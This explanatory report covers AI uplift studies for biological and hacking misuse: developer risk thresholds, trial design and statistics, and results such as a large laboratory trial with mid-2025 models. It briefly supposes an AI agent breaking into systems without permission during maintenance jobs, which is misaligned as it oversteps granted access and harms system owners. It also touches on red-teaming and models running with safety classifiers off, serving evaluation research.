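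Gupta and colleagues say that exceeding the threshold does not show that anyone could carry out a plan, that anyone has tried to, or that the model is available without safeguards. Nobody carried out the plans, and the success figures are experts' guesses about written plans.

Amazon then trained the model to resist the radiological requests and updated its content filters. When the researchers retested the altered model, it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The original finding therefore applied to a version that Amazon did not release widely.

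### Acting before the evidence is in

Developers have often added safeguards before they had evidence of this quality. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections because it could not rule out the level of biological uplift that called for them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that Claude Opus 4 had advised novices more effectively than earlier models in internal tests, according to a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. In 2026 Anthropic still used these protections for models it treated as meeting CB-1.

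OpenAI has used its High level in a similar way. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it strengthened safeguards and expanded testing. With Astra, OpenAI acted as a precaution on hacking in August 2026, and by September it had working attacks to support the Critical rating. For biology, OpenAI writes in its summary that Astra "reaches" the High level, but in the detailed discussion it concludes only that the model should be treated as High as a precaution, and adds that laboratory uplift studies may change this. People who read only the summary could think OpenAI had demonstrated the capability, when it had only failed to rule it out.

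In September 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than Claude Sonnet 5.5. It treated both models as able to help with known weapons, and judged that neither reached the threshold for novel ones. The broader safeguards also restrict biology research that people could use for good or harm. Since the two models were on the same side of both thresholds, the difference in protection must reflect a judgement about how capable each model was, beyond whether it had crossed a threshold.

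SecureBio makes the clearest case for acting early. It ranks evidence about biological risk in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, capability evaluations, real-world uplift studies, and actual incidents or near misses. Even after an incident, investigators could struggle to show that AI made the difference. A large uplift study costs millions of dollars, while developing a test costs tens or hundreds of thousands, and researchers might manage one such study a year while new models appear far more often. A false negative, where a developer wrongly rules out a danger, is also worse than a false positive, because it could contribute to mass deaths, whereas a false positive leads to unnecessary safeguards.

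A simple calculation shows how much this asymmetry can justify. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 100 times as costly as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one. If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worthwhile when

100q > 1 − q

or when q exceeds about 1%. Evidence far too weak to show that a release will cause harm could easily leave the probability above 1%.

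A critic can object that a developer who follows this reasoning would never know when to stop restricting models. No test excludes every danger, and when the possible outcome is terrible enough, almost any remaining doubt seems to justify a restriction. The restrictions on each model would carry over to the next, and researchers would lose useful help even though no one had shown that the restrictions prevented an attack. The critic could add that models from mid-2025, the period of Claude Opus 4, produced no significant uplift on the main measure in a laboratory trial listed by Gupta and colleagues.

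One reply is that the cost ratio itself determines when to stop testing, and Kaur shows how to convert it into a number of tests. The example uses the same ratio of 100 to 1 and starts from even odds that the rate of harmful answers is at some worrying level or half that. If the worrying level is 1%, 915 independent prompts with no harmful answers would justify release. The number rises to 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Raising the cost ratio to 10,000 to 1 only doubles these figures, whereas making the harm ten times rarer multiplies them by about ten. High stakes alone therefore don't require endless testing, but a harm can be too rare for any practical test to provide enough evidence. For such harms, Kaur would rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger tests.

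This only partly answers the objection, because the rarest harms are often the ones that worry developers most. Other evidence has to be obtainable, and the developer has to be willing to act on it. SecureBio proposes using a few large uplift studies to learn which test scores predict real help, so that cheaper tests could later replace the studies. A developer can also fix a specific problem and measure again, as Amazon did in its retest. Precautions can also vary in strength, as Anthropic's lighter safeguards for Sonnet 5.5 show.

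The case for acting on a threshold alone is therefore stronger for safeguards that a developer can loosen later than for restrictions that nobody plans to revisit. A developer could answer much of the objection by stating in advance which uplift result would lead it to relax a precaution. OpenAI has named the kind of study that might change Astra's biological rating, but has not said what result would be enough.

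## Designing an uplift study

Uplift studies, the kind of evidence that might change Astra's biological rating, are usually randomised controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, so the two groups start out alike on average. A difference in success too large to attribute to chance is therefore probably due to the model.

Medicine has used such trials for decades, but their use for AI is new. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, seven of which concerned misuse. The median study had 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews reveal little about the studies developers run privately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines that draw on medicine, psychology,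 economics and software engineering. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

### The quantity to estimate

The hospital claim already specifies the comparison a study would need, between criminal groups with the new model and criminal groups with the tools available the day before launch. Researchers also have to decide whether to measure how well users do with AI now or how well they would do a few years after launch, with practice. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate the two. To estimate later performance, a study needs participants who have been trained to use the model.

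Suppose researchers test 400 groups on a replica of the hospital's network, with these invented results:

| | Got in | Failed | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |
| Control | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5% |

Statisticians have three common ways to express the gap. "Risk" in their names means only the probability of the outcome.

- **Risk difference:** one rate minus the other, 10% − 5% = 5 percentage points.
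- **Risk ratio:** one rate divided by the other, 10% ÷ 5% = 2.
- **Odds ratio:** successes divided by failures in one group, over the same fraction in the other, (20 ÷ 180) ÷ (10 ÷ 190) ≈ 2.1.

If 5% of groups break in without the model and 10% do with it, a critic could correctly report that the model doubles break-ins, and the developer could correctly reply that nine in ten groups still failed with it. The risk ratio is 2, as it is when the success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, which adds one break-in per thousand attempts, or from 40% to 80%, which adds 400. In that last case the odds ratio is 6, which a careless reader might take to mean that success became six times as likely. The risk difference, which is the success rate with the model minus the rate without it, is the most useful of the three for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of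 extra successes.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer to measure uplift as a ratio, U = HAI ÷ H, where HAI is performance with AI and H is performance without it. Their reason is that a ratio has no units and so can be compared across tasks. Such comparisons work for success rates but not for experts' marks, because the ratio of two marks depends on where the scale starts. If a plan's mark rises from 2 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 10, the ratio is 2, but if the same scale is numbered 1 to 11, the mark rises from 3 to 5 and the ratio is about 1.7.

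If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has enabled something new. A small study can produce that warning by chance. When 0 of 50 control participants succeed, the true success rate without the model could still be almost 6%, and a single success in the group using the model would make U infinite.

### Participants and task

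Researchers can't recruit terrorists or ransomware gangs, so they recruit people of similar skill. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people, of whom 527 took part. Each participant received a page on an invented attacker's life and motives and, in three of the four scenarios, a budget of $7,500. A profile like this can specify the attacker's resources, but it can't make a student as persistent as the attacker.

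The task has to be harmless as well as informative. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. They concluded from this pilot that a good stand-in task should be safe even when a novice makes mistakes, and hard enough that few people manage it without AI. It should resemble what the imagined attacker would do, and performance should be judged by measurements rather than an observer's impression. The task should also be divided into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next.

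In one uplift study, the task was too easy, since most of the control group completed it, although experts had helped people who got stuck. The researchers recommend taking a realistic procedure and adding obstacles, such as mislabelled samples or missing ingredients, rather than searching for an ideal one.

An uplift study that substitutes a harmless task for a harmful one needs evidence that success at the first predicts success at the second. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks for similarity and accepting a stand-in only if it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data. That is a low bar, since up to three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained, and nobody can ethically do the final check of whether the stand-in predicts success with a real weapon. Validation is easier in hacking studies because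 a replica network can be close to the real thing. But a hacking study has to pick a few routes of attack, and finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

### Tools, model version and safeguards

The control group's tools define the baseline, so the groups should differ only in their access to the AI. The guidelines recommend that both groups work in the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group, so that researchers don't mistake the benefit of a better screen layout for uplift.

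Participants in the model group need to use the same version of the model throughout the study. A practitioner planning a hacking study told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had readily run code but refused more often after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Only the developer can guarantee access to an unchanged version.

Whether to leave the safeguards on depends on the claim. The hospital claim concerns the public service, so its study needs refusals and monitoring switched on. A study without them estimates what an attacker could do with stolen weights or a reliable way around the refusals. A study could test both conditions, but the extra group would need its own participants. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting model tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state the exact model version and which safeguards were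 active.

### Duration, pay and scoring

A novice may need weeks to learn a laboratory skill, so a study that lasts an afternoon will miss any help from AI that comes only with practice. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, 2026). But longer studies leave more time for models to change and for participants to swap advice. Paying a bonus for success involves a similar trade-off, because it imitates an attacker's motivation but also gives the control group a reason to use AI in secret.

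Under the guidelines, researchers should name one primary outcome before they start. Active Site chose completion of the whole workflow and treated the individual tasks as secondary. Researchers who don't commit to a primary outcome can measure many things and report whichever one improved. If a model provides no uplift and researchers run 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

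Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, and those who expect it to help may try harder. The people who mark the results can be kept unaware of who had one, as they were in Gupta and colleagues' study. At least four experts marked each plan in that study, and another joined when two marks differed by three points or more on an 11-point scale. The hospital study would hardly need markers, because the replica's logs would record whether anyone reached the patient files.

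Pre-registration means filing the study plan, including the primary outcome and the analysis, before collecting data. Because a public plan for a weapons study could help attackers, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep a confidential register. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which findings would have disproved their conclusions, and whether they registered these in advance. Experts can also register predictions. In a METR post, one of the Active Site trial's organisers attributes the trial's influence partly to forecasts, because the result surprised most of the specialists and some then lowered their estimates of risk.

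### How many participants

The 95% confidence interval for the invented hospital result (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from just below zero to about 10 percentage points, so even with 400 groups, an apparent doubling could be due to chance.

Researchers choose the sample size to limit two errors. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the model makes no difference. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For two success rates p₁ (control) and p₂ (model), a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

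n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5% and 0.84 to 80% power. Active Site's control group completed the workflow 6.6% of the time. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, the calculation is

n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.0044 ≈ 320

The study needs roughly 320 people in each group, or 640 in all, to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. A trial of 153 people would detect a real doubling less than a third of the time. It would reach 80% power only if the model raised the success rate to about 22%, so a doubling remains quite possible even if a trial of that size finds "no significant difference".

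The choice of baseline affects the number of groups a trial needs more than anything else. In the earlier illustration, 2% of groups got into the hospital with the internet alone, 8% with existing AI models and 9% with the new one. Comparing the new model with the internet would take about 160 groups on each side. Comparing it with existing models would take about 12,200 on each side, or 122,000 participants at five people to a group. A trial can therefore measure what AI adds to the internet far more easily than what the new model adds to existing ones, although the decision whether to release the new model depends on the second measurement.

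### What goes wrong

Some problems leave traces in the data, and others have to be inferred.

| Problem | How it shows | Effect on the measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Control participants use AI anyway | Browsing logs, screen recordings, admissions afterwards | Too low, if AI helps |
| The model changes mid-study | The same prompt gets a different answer or a refusal in later weeks | A blend of several models' effects |
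| Participants use the model badly | Unused features, better results among experienced users | Too low for a practised attacker |
| Nobody can finish the task | Success near zero in both groups | Near zero, whatever the model adds |
| Honest volunteers stand in for attackers | Seldom visible in the data | Too low or too high |

An uplift study needs many more participants if some of the control group secretly use the model. Suppose the model doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, and a quarter of the control group use it with the same benefit. The control group's success rate rises to 8.25%, the ratio between the two groups falls from 2 to 1.6, and the number of participants needed in each group nearly doubles to about 610. Practitioners suggested issuing locked-down laptops, or letting participants admit to cheating without penalty at the end.

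Excluding participants who cheated can bias the result, because they may differ from everyone else. Under the guidelines, the main analysis compares all participants by the group they were assigned to (intention-to-treat). As a check, researchers can divide the observed gap in success rates by the difference in actual use. Here the gap is 4.95 percentage points and use differs by 75 points (100% against 25%), so the corrected effect is 4.95 ÷ 0.75 = 6.6 points, which is the true value. The correction assumes that being assigned the model affects success only through using it.

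Poor use of the model is harder to correct. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though photographs might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment. Researchers can train participants, or measure their experience with AI beforehand and balance it across the groups. But according to the guidelines, testing whether experienced users gain more than beginners requires about four times as many participants as testing for the overall effect.

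If a task is divided into segments, it can be informative even when nobody finishes it, because the model may still help people get further. There is no similar fix for the problem of using honest volunteers to stand in for attackers. Volunteers may give up sooner than a committed attacker and may not try to trick the model past a refusal. They may also be better educated and more diligent than the attackers they stand in for.

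### Strict tests or careful description

For novel claims about AI's effects, the guidelines set the significance threshold at p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, where p is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model made no difference. The guidelines are stricter because early studies set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse their data. In the example above, the stricter threshold would raise the number of people needed in each group from 320 to about 540.

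Romero-Severson and colleagues reject formal hypothesis testing for these studies. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and that the studies will usually be too small. They would rather record who made which mistake and how the model was involved. While preparing their pilot, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observations like this can suggest a safeguard, such as having models refuse to give detailed instructions for particular laboratory machines.

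One rule of thumb for the size of an uplift study is one divided by the chance that the attacker gives up after a failure. An attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure will make about 100 attempts on average, so the study should include about 100 people using the model to detect help that works once in 100 tries. Even then, the chance of at least one such success in the study is only 63%.

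A description can explain how a model helps but can't establish that it helped. In the pilot, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues keep significance tests but, like SecureBio, worry more about missing a danger than about a false alarm. They recommend 95% power, at the ordinary 5% level, to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. Detecting a fivefold increase from a baseline of 6.6% would take only about 53 people in each group, but a study of that size could easily miss a doubling. They also warn against strict corrections for multiple tests because these can hide real risks. Gupta and colleagues applied one such correction, Bonferroni, which divides the 5% level by the number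 of tests.

The strict bar is reasonable for someone claiming that a model raises success. It becomes dangerous when a developer treats a result that falls short of it as reassurance, because a stricter bar excludes more real effects. Anyone claiming that a model is safe should have to show that any uplift is smaller than a limit fixed beforehand. Equivalence tests check this, and both the guidelines and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend them. With a limit of two percentage points, the invented hospital result would establish neither uplift nor safety, because its interval includes zero and extends far beyond the limit.

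### Should uplift be the main safety measure?

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift to become a core measure of AI safety. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, usually stops once the model gives one, so nobody learns whether a person could have used the answer or found it elsewhere. Scores on safety benchmarks often rise simply because models become more capable overall.

The METR post is more cautious, although its author helped run one of the largest laboratory trials. That trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. It tested novices doing laboratory work, not teams of experts designing new weapons, who are harder to recruit and whose success is harder to define. It may also have understated how much the models help people who learn to use them better. The post concludes that trials like this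 can't be the sole basis for judging risk, and Paskov and colleagues likewise want policy to rest on several studies with different designs.

The practical proposals differ less than this suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that developers can't run a trial for every model and, like SecureBio, would use past trials to predict uplift from test scores. Doing so reliably would take many comparable trials, which don't yet exist. METR's author suggests large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. That schedule suits a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can tighten safeguards if a trial finds worrying uplift, but not a model with downloadable weights, because by then people will have copies.

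Uplift is the right thing to measure when testing whether a release makes attacks more likely to succeed, because no other test compares people with and without the model. However, the results arrive too late to be a good trigger for safeguards.

### When an agent acts alone

An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, may need only a goal from its user. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, people with AI, and AI alone, and the last condition becomes important for agents. Suppose groups of criminals get into the replica hospital 5% of the time unaided and 42% of the time with an agent, while the agent alone succeeds 40% of the time. The uplift ratio is 42 ÷ 5 = 8.4. Dividing instead by the higher of the two separate success rates gives 42 ÷ 40 = 1.05, so the criminals add almost nothing beyond telling the agent to start.

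Uplift in this case is still the gap between what those people could bring about with the agent and without it. But a teenager and a veteran hacker would do about equally well with the agent, so a study could replace most of its participants with repeated runs of it. The number of people who can start the agent then matters far more than their skill or training.

If an agent causes harm that nobody asked for, there is no attacker whose success rate could serve as a baseline, so researchers can instead compare different ways of doing the same legitimate job. Suppose a company's new agent breaks into a system without permission in three of 10,000 maintenance jobs, while the previous agent did so in one of 10,000. The new agent adds two break-ins per 10,000 jobs. Careful human staff might have no break-ins, in which case the ratio of the agent's rate to theirs would be infinite and of little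 use to the company. To measure such rates, researchers would randomly assign jobs rather than people. The 33 guidelines cover trials with human participants and include the caveat that they may become inadequate as AI systems grow more autonomous.

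## What uplift studies have found, and how far the results carry over

Most published uplift studies concern biology, and their results depend heavily on the task. People with little training answer written questions much better with a model than with internet search alone. But in the one large trial of such people doing laboratory work, access to a model made no significant difference on the main measure. For hacking, there appears to be no published randomised trial that compares people with and without a model. Developers know a good deal about what their models can attack without human help, but no human trial supports the claim about hospital break-ins.

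### Written plans and answers

The first sizeable studies came out in early 2024 and tested models from the year before. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, the think tank RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan an attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models were ordinary public versions, and their refusals hindered the participants.

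OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of each group a version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but these differences could have been due to chance. Neither study is strong evidence about current models.

Anthropic has since run its own plan-writing trials. In 2025 it reported mild uplift for novices, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. It also tested biologists with doctorates, and those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, reported alongside Claude Mythos Preview, the average score was 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, and the assessors again judged no plan fully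 viable. Participants in such trials get credit for each part they get right, but a single error can make a real attempt fail. Scores can therefore rise a lot without any increase in the chance of success.

The UK AI Security Institute used a measure closer to success, which was whether non-experts could write a workable protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of doing so as those without. How much this raises the success rate depends on the rate without a model, since the same odds ratio takes 10% to 34%, or 50% to 82%.

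Odds also need careful interpretation in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the company Scale AI. The study tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks either with models or without. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

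Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio.

Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight task sets. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI. The exception was a long virology design task, on which novices with internet access but no model scored 58% and those with models scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the advantage disappeared because they had given both groups the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. Part of a model's uplift may come from finding the right source, which would not help an attacker who already has it.

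### Why novices score below the models they use

The Virology Capabilities Test, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 56%, has 322 troubleshooting questions. In the Scale AI study, novices scored 5% on it with internet search and 28% with models, while experts averaged 22%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score 55% to 61% when they take the test alone. Novices with models scored higher than experts, but only about half as high as current models alone.

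Part of the gap is due to timing, since the novices used models from 2025 and the highest scores belong to later ones. But the novices also scored lower than models from the same period on other tests. They scored 25% on a molecular biology test, compared with 49% for a model alone, and 42% on LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory research questions, compared with 61% for a model alone.

Another possible reason is that the novices often couldn't recognise a mistake when they checked the models' answers. About 83% of those with models tried to verify the answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Changing a model's answer was also risky, because an answer counted only if it picked out every correct statement from a list of four to ten.

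Novices overruling the model is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If a novice had a model that scored 56%, and scored 5% on the questions where they rejected its answer, they would have to reject more than half its answers to end up at 28%. Weaker models and poorly worded questions probably account for some of the difference.

Novices with models did as well as the models alone or better on two tests. They roughly tied with the models on a test about human pathogens, and they scored 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, compared with 21% for the best model. However, a few participants had found questions from that exam posted in full online, which weakens the second result.

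Trusting the model more would have helped these novices because its judgment was usually better than theirs. But trusting it more could ruin an experiment if the model is wrong. The participants also judged their own answers poorly. Those with models were right only about 45% of the time when they reported complete confidence.

### Laboratory work

The Los Alamos pilot had only five people in each group, too few to settle anything, but it shows where the groups diverged. On the first day, when participants had to get bacteria to take up new DNA, four of five people in the internet group and all five in the ChatGPT group succeeded. On the second day, one of the remaining four in the internet group succeeded, compared with three of five in the ChatGPT group. Everyone who reached the third day finished. After a second attempt, four of the five people in the ChatGPT group had completed the task.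 Romero-Severson and colleagues give the internet group's final total as three of five, but the successes they report for each attempt add up to two. Some participants complained that ChatGPT's long answers slowed them down.

The Active Site trial was far larger, with 153 participants recruited around Boston. They had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences, so many had studied biology but had little laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025.

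Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had their safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous content) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant items, and keep trying until they succeeded or ran out of time. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

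Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. Together they represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
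| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row was the primary outcome. Four of the 77 people who could use models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

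The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, where participants who had them succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, but that comparison excludes people who dropped out and so loses some of the protection of random assignment. Hong divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. The models apparently helped people start the tasks and get further, but did not lead more of them to finish.

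### What the null result excludes

Specialists and experienced forecasters who had not seen the results predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish, a gain of 15 percentage points. A standard calculation from the actual counts gives a 95% interval from about 10 points worse with models to about 7 points better. This interval excludes the gain predicted for these participants and models.

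The forecasters expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. The trial does not rule out that 2.25-fold increase, which lies inside its interval. But the forecasters overestimated how many people would succeed without AI, so the same ratio would mean far fewer extra successes than they expected. The trial's designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds.

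After seeing the results, Hong combined all five tasks in a statistical model. On this analysis, AI models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the primary outcome by coincidence.) The probability that AI models help at all is about 86%, and they are unlikely to multiply success by much more than 2.5.

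The 1.42 applies to one typical task. For the whole core sequence, the analysis gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 to get the effect on the sequence would give 2.9, but this would be a mistake because the tasks depended on one another and the same people tended to do well or badly throughout. The 1.42 and 1.32 both come from a model chosen after the fact, so they deserve less weight than a planned result. Still, they summarize the evidence better than "no uplift" does, since the results on four of the five tasks were in the direction of uplift.

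The result is more reassuring because participants had free access to several leading models without the usual filters, and a public service with filters would probably have helped them no more. Other conditions limit how far the result carries over. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying their own product from one stage to the next. But a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks or build better tools around the models. Hong warns against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

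### Bad advice or lack of practice

Models that know so much about virology may have helped so little because lab work relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques performed. Another possible explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's organisers, told Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

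Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went through the conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out which mattered more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focused on DNA assembly. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable way to join them. They could do this on a computer, so a good model should have been especially useful.

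In the trial's original records, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have failed in the lab work. But many had requested both right and wrong pieces. The notebooks showed that 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, a rate of 41% instead of the 21% implied by the original records.

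This weakens the idea that poor manual skill was the main obstacle, but it doesn't show that better advice would have given everyone a 41% chance of success. The people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that those who started with the wrong materials might have failed later anyway.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people also overrate this barrier because the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and can learn to follow a whole protocol in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual describes. They point to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter a yearly competition in engineering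 biological systems, and argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, which the organisers had expected to be hard, but few people in either group produced the virus. Students in a competition also usually have teachers and teammates, whom a lone attacker would lack unless a model can take their place.

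### Carrying a result over to a newer model

By early November 2026 there appeared to be no published laboratory trial using 2026 models, so anyone judging a current release has to extrapolate from the results of people who used mid-2025 models.

A finding of uplift is more likely to hold for later models than a finding of no uplift. If last year's model helped people succeed, a more capable successor will probably help them at least as much, provided it is equally willing to answer. A null result may not hold, because the successor may avoid the mistakes that held people back. A null result can also become outdated for an unchanged model, because users learn and outside developers build tools that make the model more useful, which METR (2026) notes may take months.

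Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written prompts better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. That is plausible, but newer models still make many errors in related work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), published in October, tested eight models on designing complete protocols for assembling DNA. GPT-6 Astra passed 135 of 500 attempts, or 27%, and the others passed between 4% and 19%. Most of Astra's failures came from errors in designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that start the copying process. A model may now choose correctly from a set of ready-made pieces and still be unable to design the whole procedure.

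In the same test, Gemini 4 Argon refused 104 of 500 attempts. A newer model can therefore give less help in practice than its predecessor, even if it has more knowledge.

SecureBio proposes using test scores to predict uplift, which would be a more systematic way to extrapolate. It calls such scores correlates of uplift. Researchers would start with a trial that has detailed records, like Active Site's, and find the points where the model's advice helped or misled people. They would then find or build an automated test of each point and check whether models that score higher on these tests also produce more uplift.

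The name comes from vaccine research. Scientists who know that a certain antibody level goes with protection from a disease can use blood samples to estimate how well a new vaccine works, without waiting for people to fall ill. Antibody levels are a surrogate outcome, a quick measurement that stands in for the result doctors care about.

Medicine also shows how surrogates fail. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed them. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died on them than on a placebo. The frequency of irregular beats predicted death in untreated patients but did not capture all of the drugs' effects.

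A strict requirement for a surrogate is that, once you know its value, knowing the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome. A test score would meet this requirement only if two models with the same score gave people the same uplift. They may not, because one could explain its answers clearly to beginners while the other gives the right answer in jargon. High scores alone have already proved insufficient, since o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions and was among the models in the Active Site trial.

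A simple calculation shows what a correlate would have to predict. In the task of assembling DNA, the chance of success with a model was

P(success) = P(right materials and method) × P(success at the bench, given those)

or 29/77 × 12/29, which is about 38% × 41% = 16%. Suppose a test shows that a new model would get 80% of participants to the right materials and method. If the bench success rate stayed at 41%, overall success would double to 33%. If the additional people were less skilled and succeeded only 25% of the time, it would rise to 26%. The automated test supplies the 80%, but only people in a laboratory can show whether 41% or 25% is the better guess.

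Checking a correlate also requires uplift results for several models, and one large trial whose participants moved freely between models provides very few. METR points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model costs little once researchers have recruited the participants. Giving different groups different models would make the next trial much more useful for this purpose, though each group would have to be large enough to give a meaningful result. Once a score determines which safeguards a developer must add, the developer also has a reason to keep the score low, and the score may stop tracking the ability it was meant to measure.

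A larger uplift figure wouldn't mean a proportionate rise in danger either, because a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the things that prevent an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

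### Carrying a result over to different people

The volunteers in a trial are rarely distributed like the people who might attempt an attack. If researchers know the uplift for each type of person, they can correct for this by reweighting:

average uplift = Σ wₖ × (pₖ with model − pₖ without)

where k stands for a type of actor, p is that type's success rate and w is its share of the attempts.

Suppose a trial consists of 80% novices and 20% people with some laboratory training, with these invented results:

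| | Without model | With model | Uplift | Share of trial | Share of likely attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 6% | 1 point | 80% | 30% |
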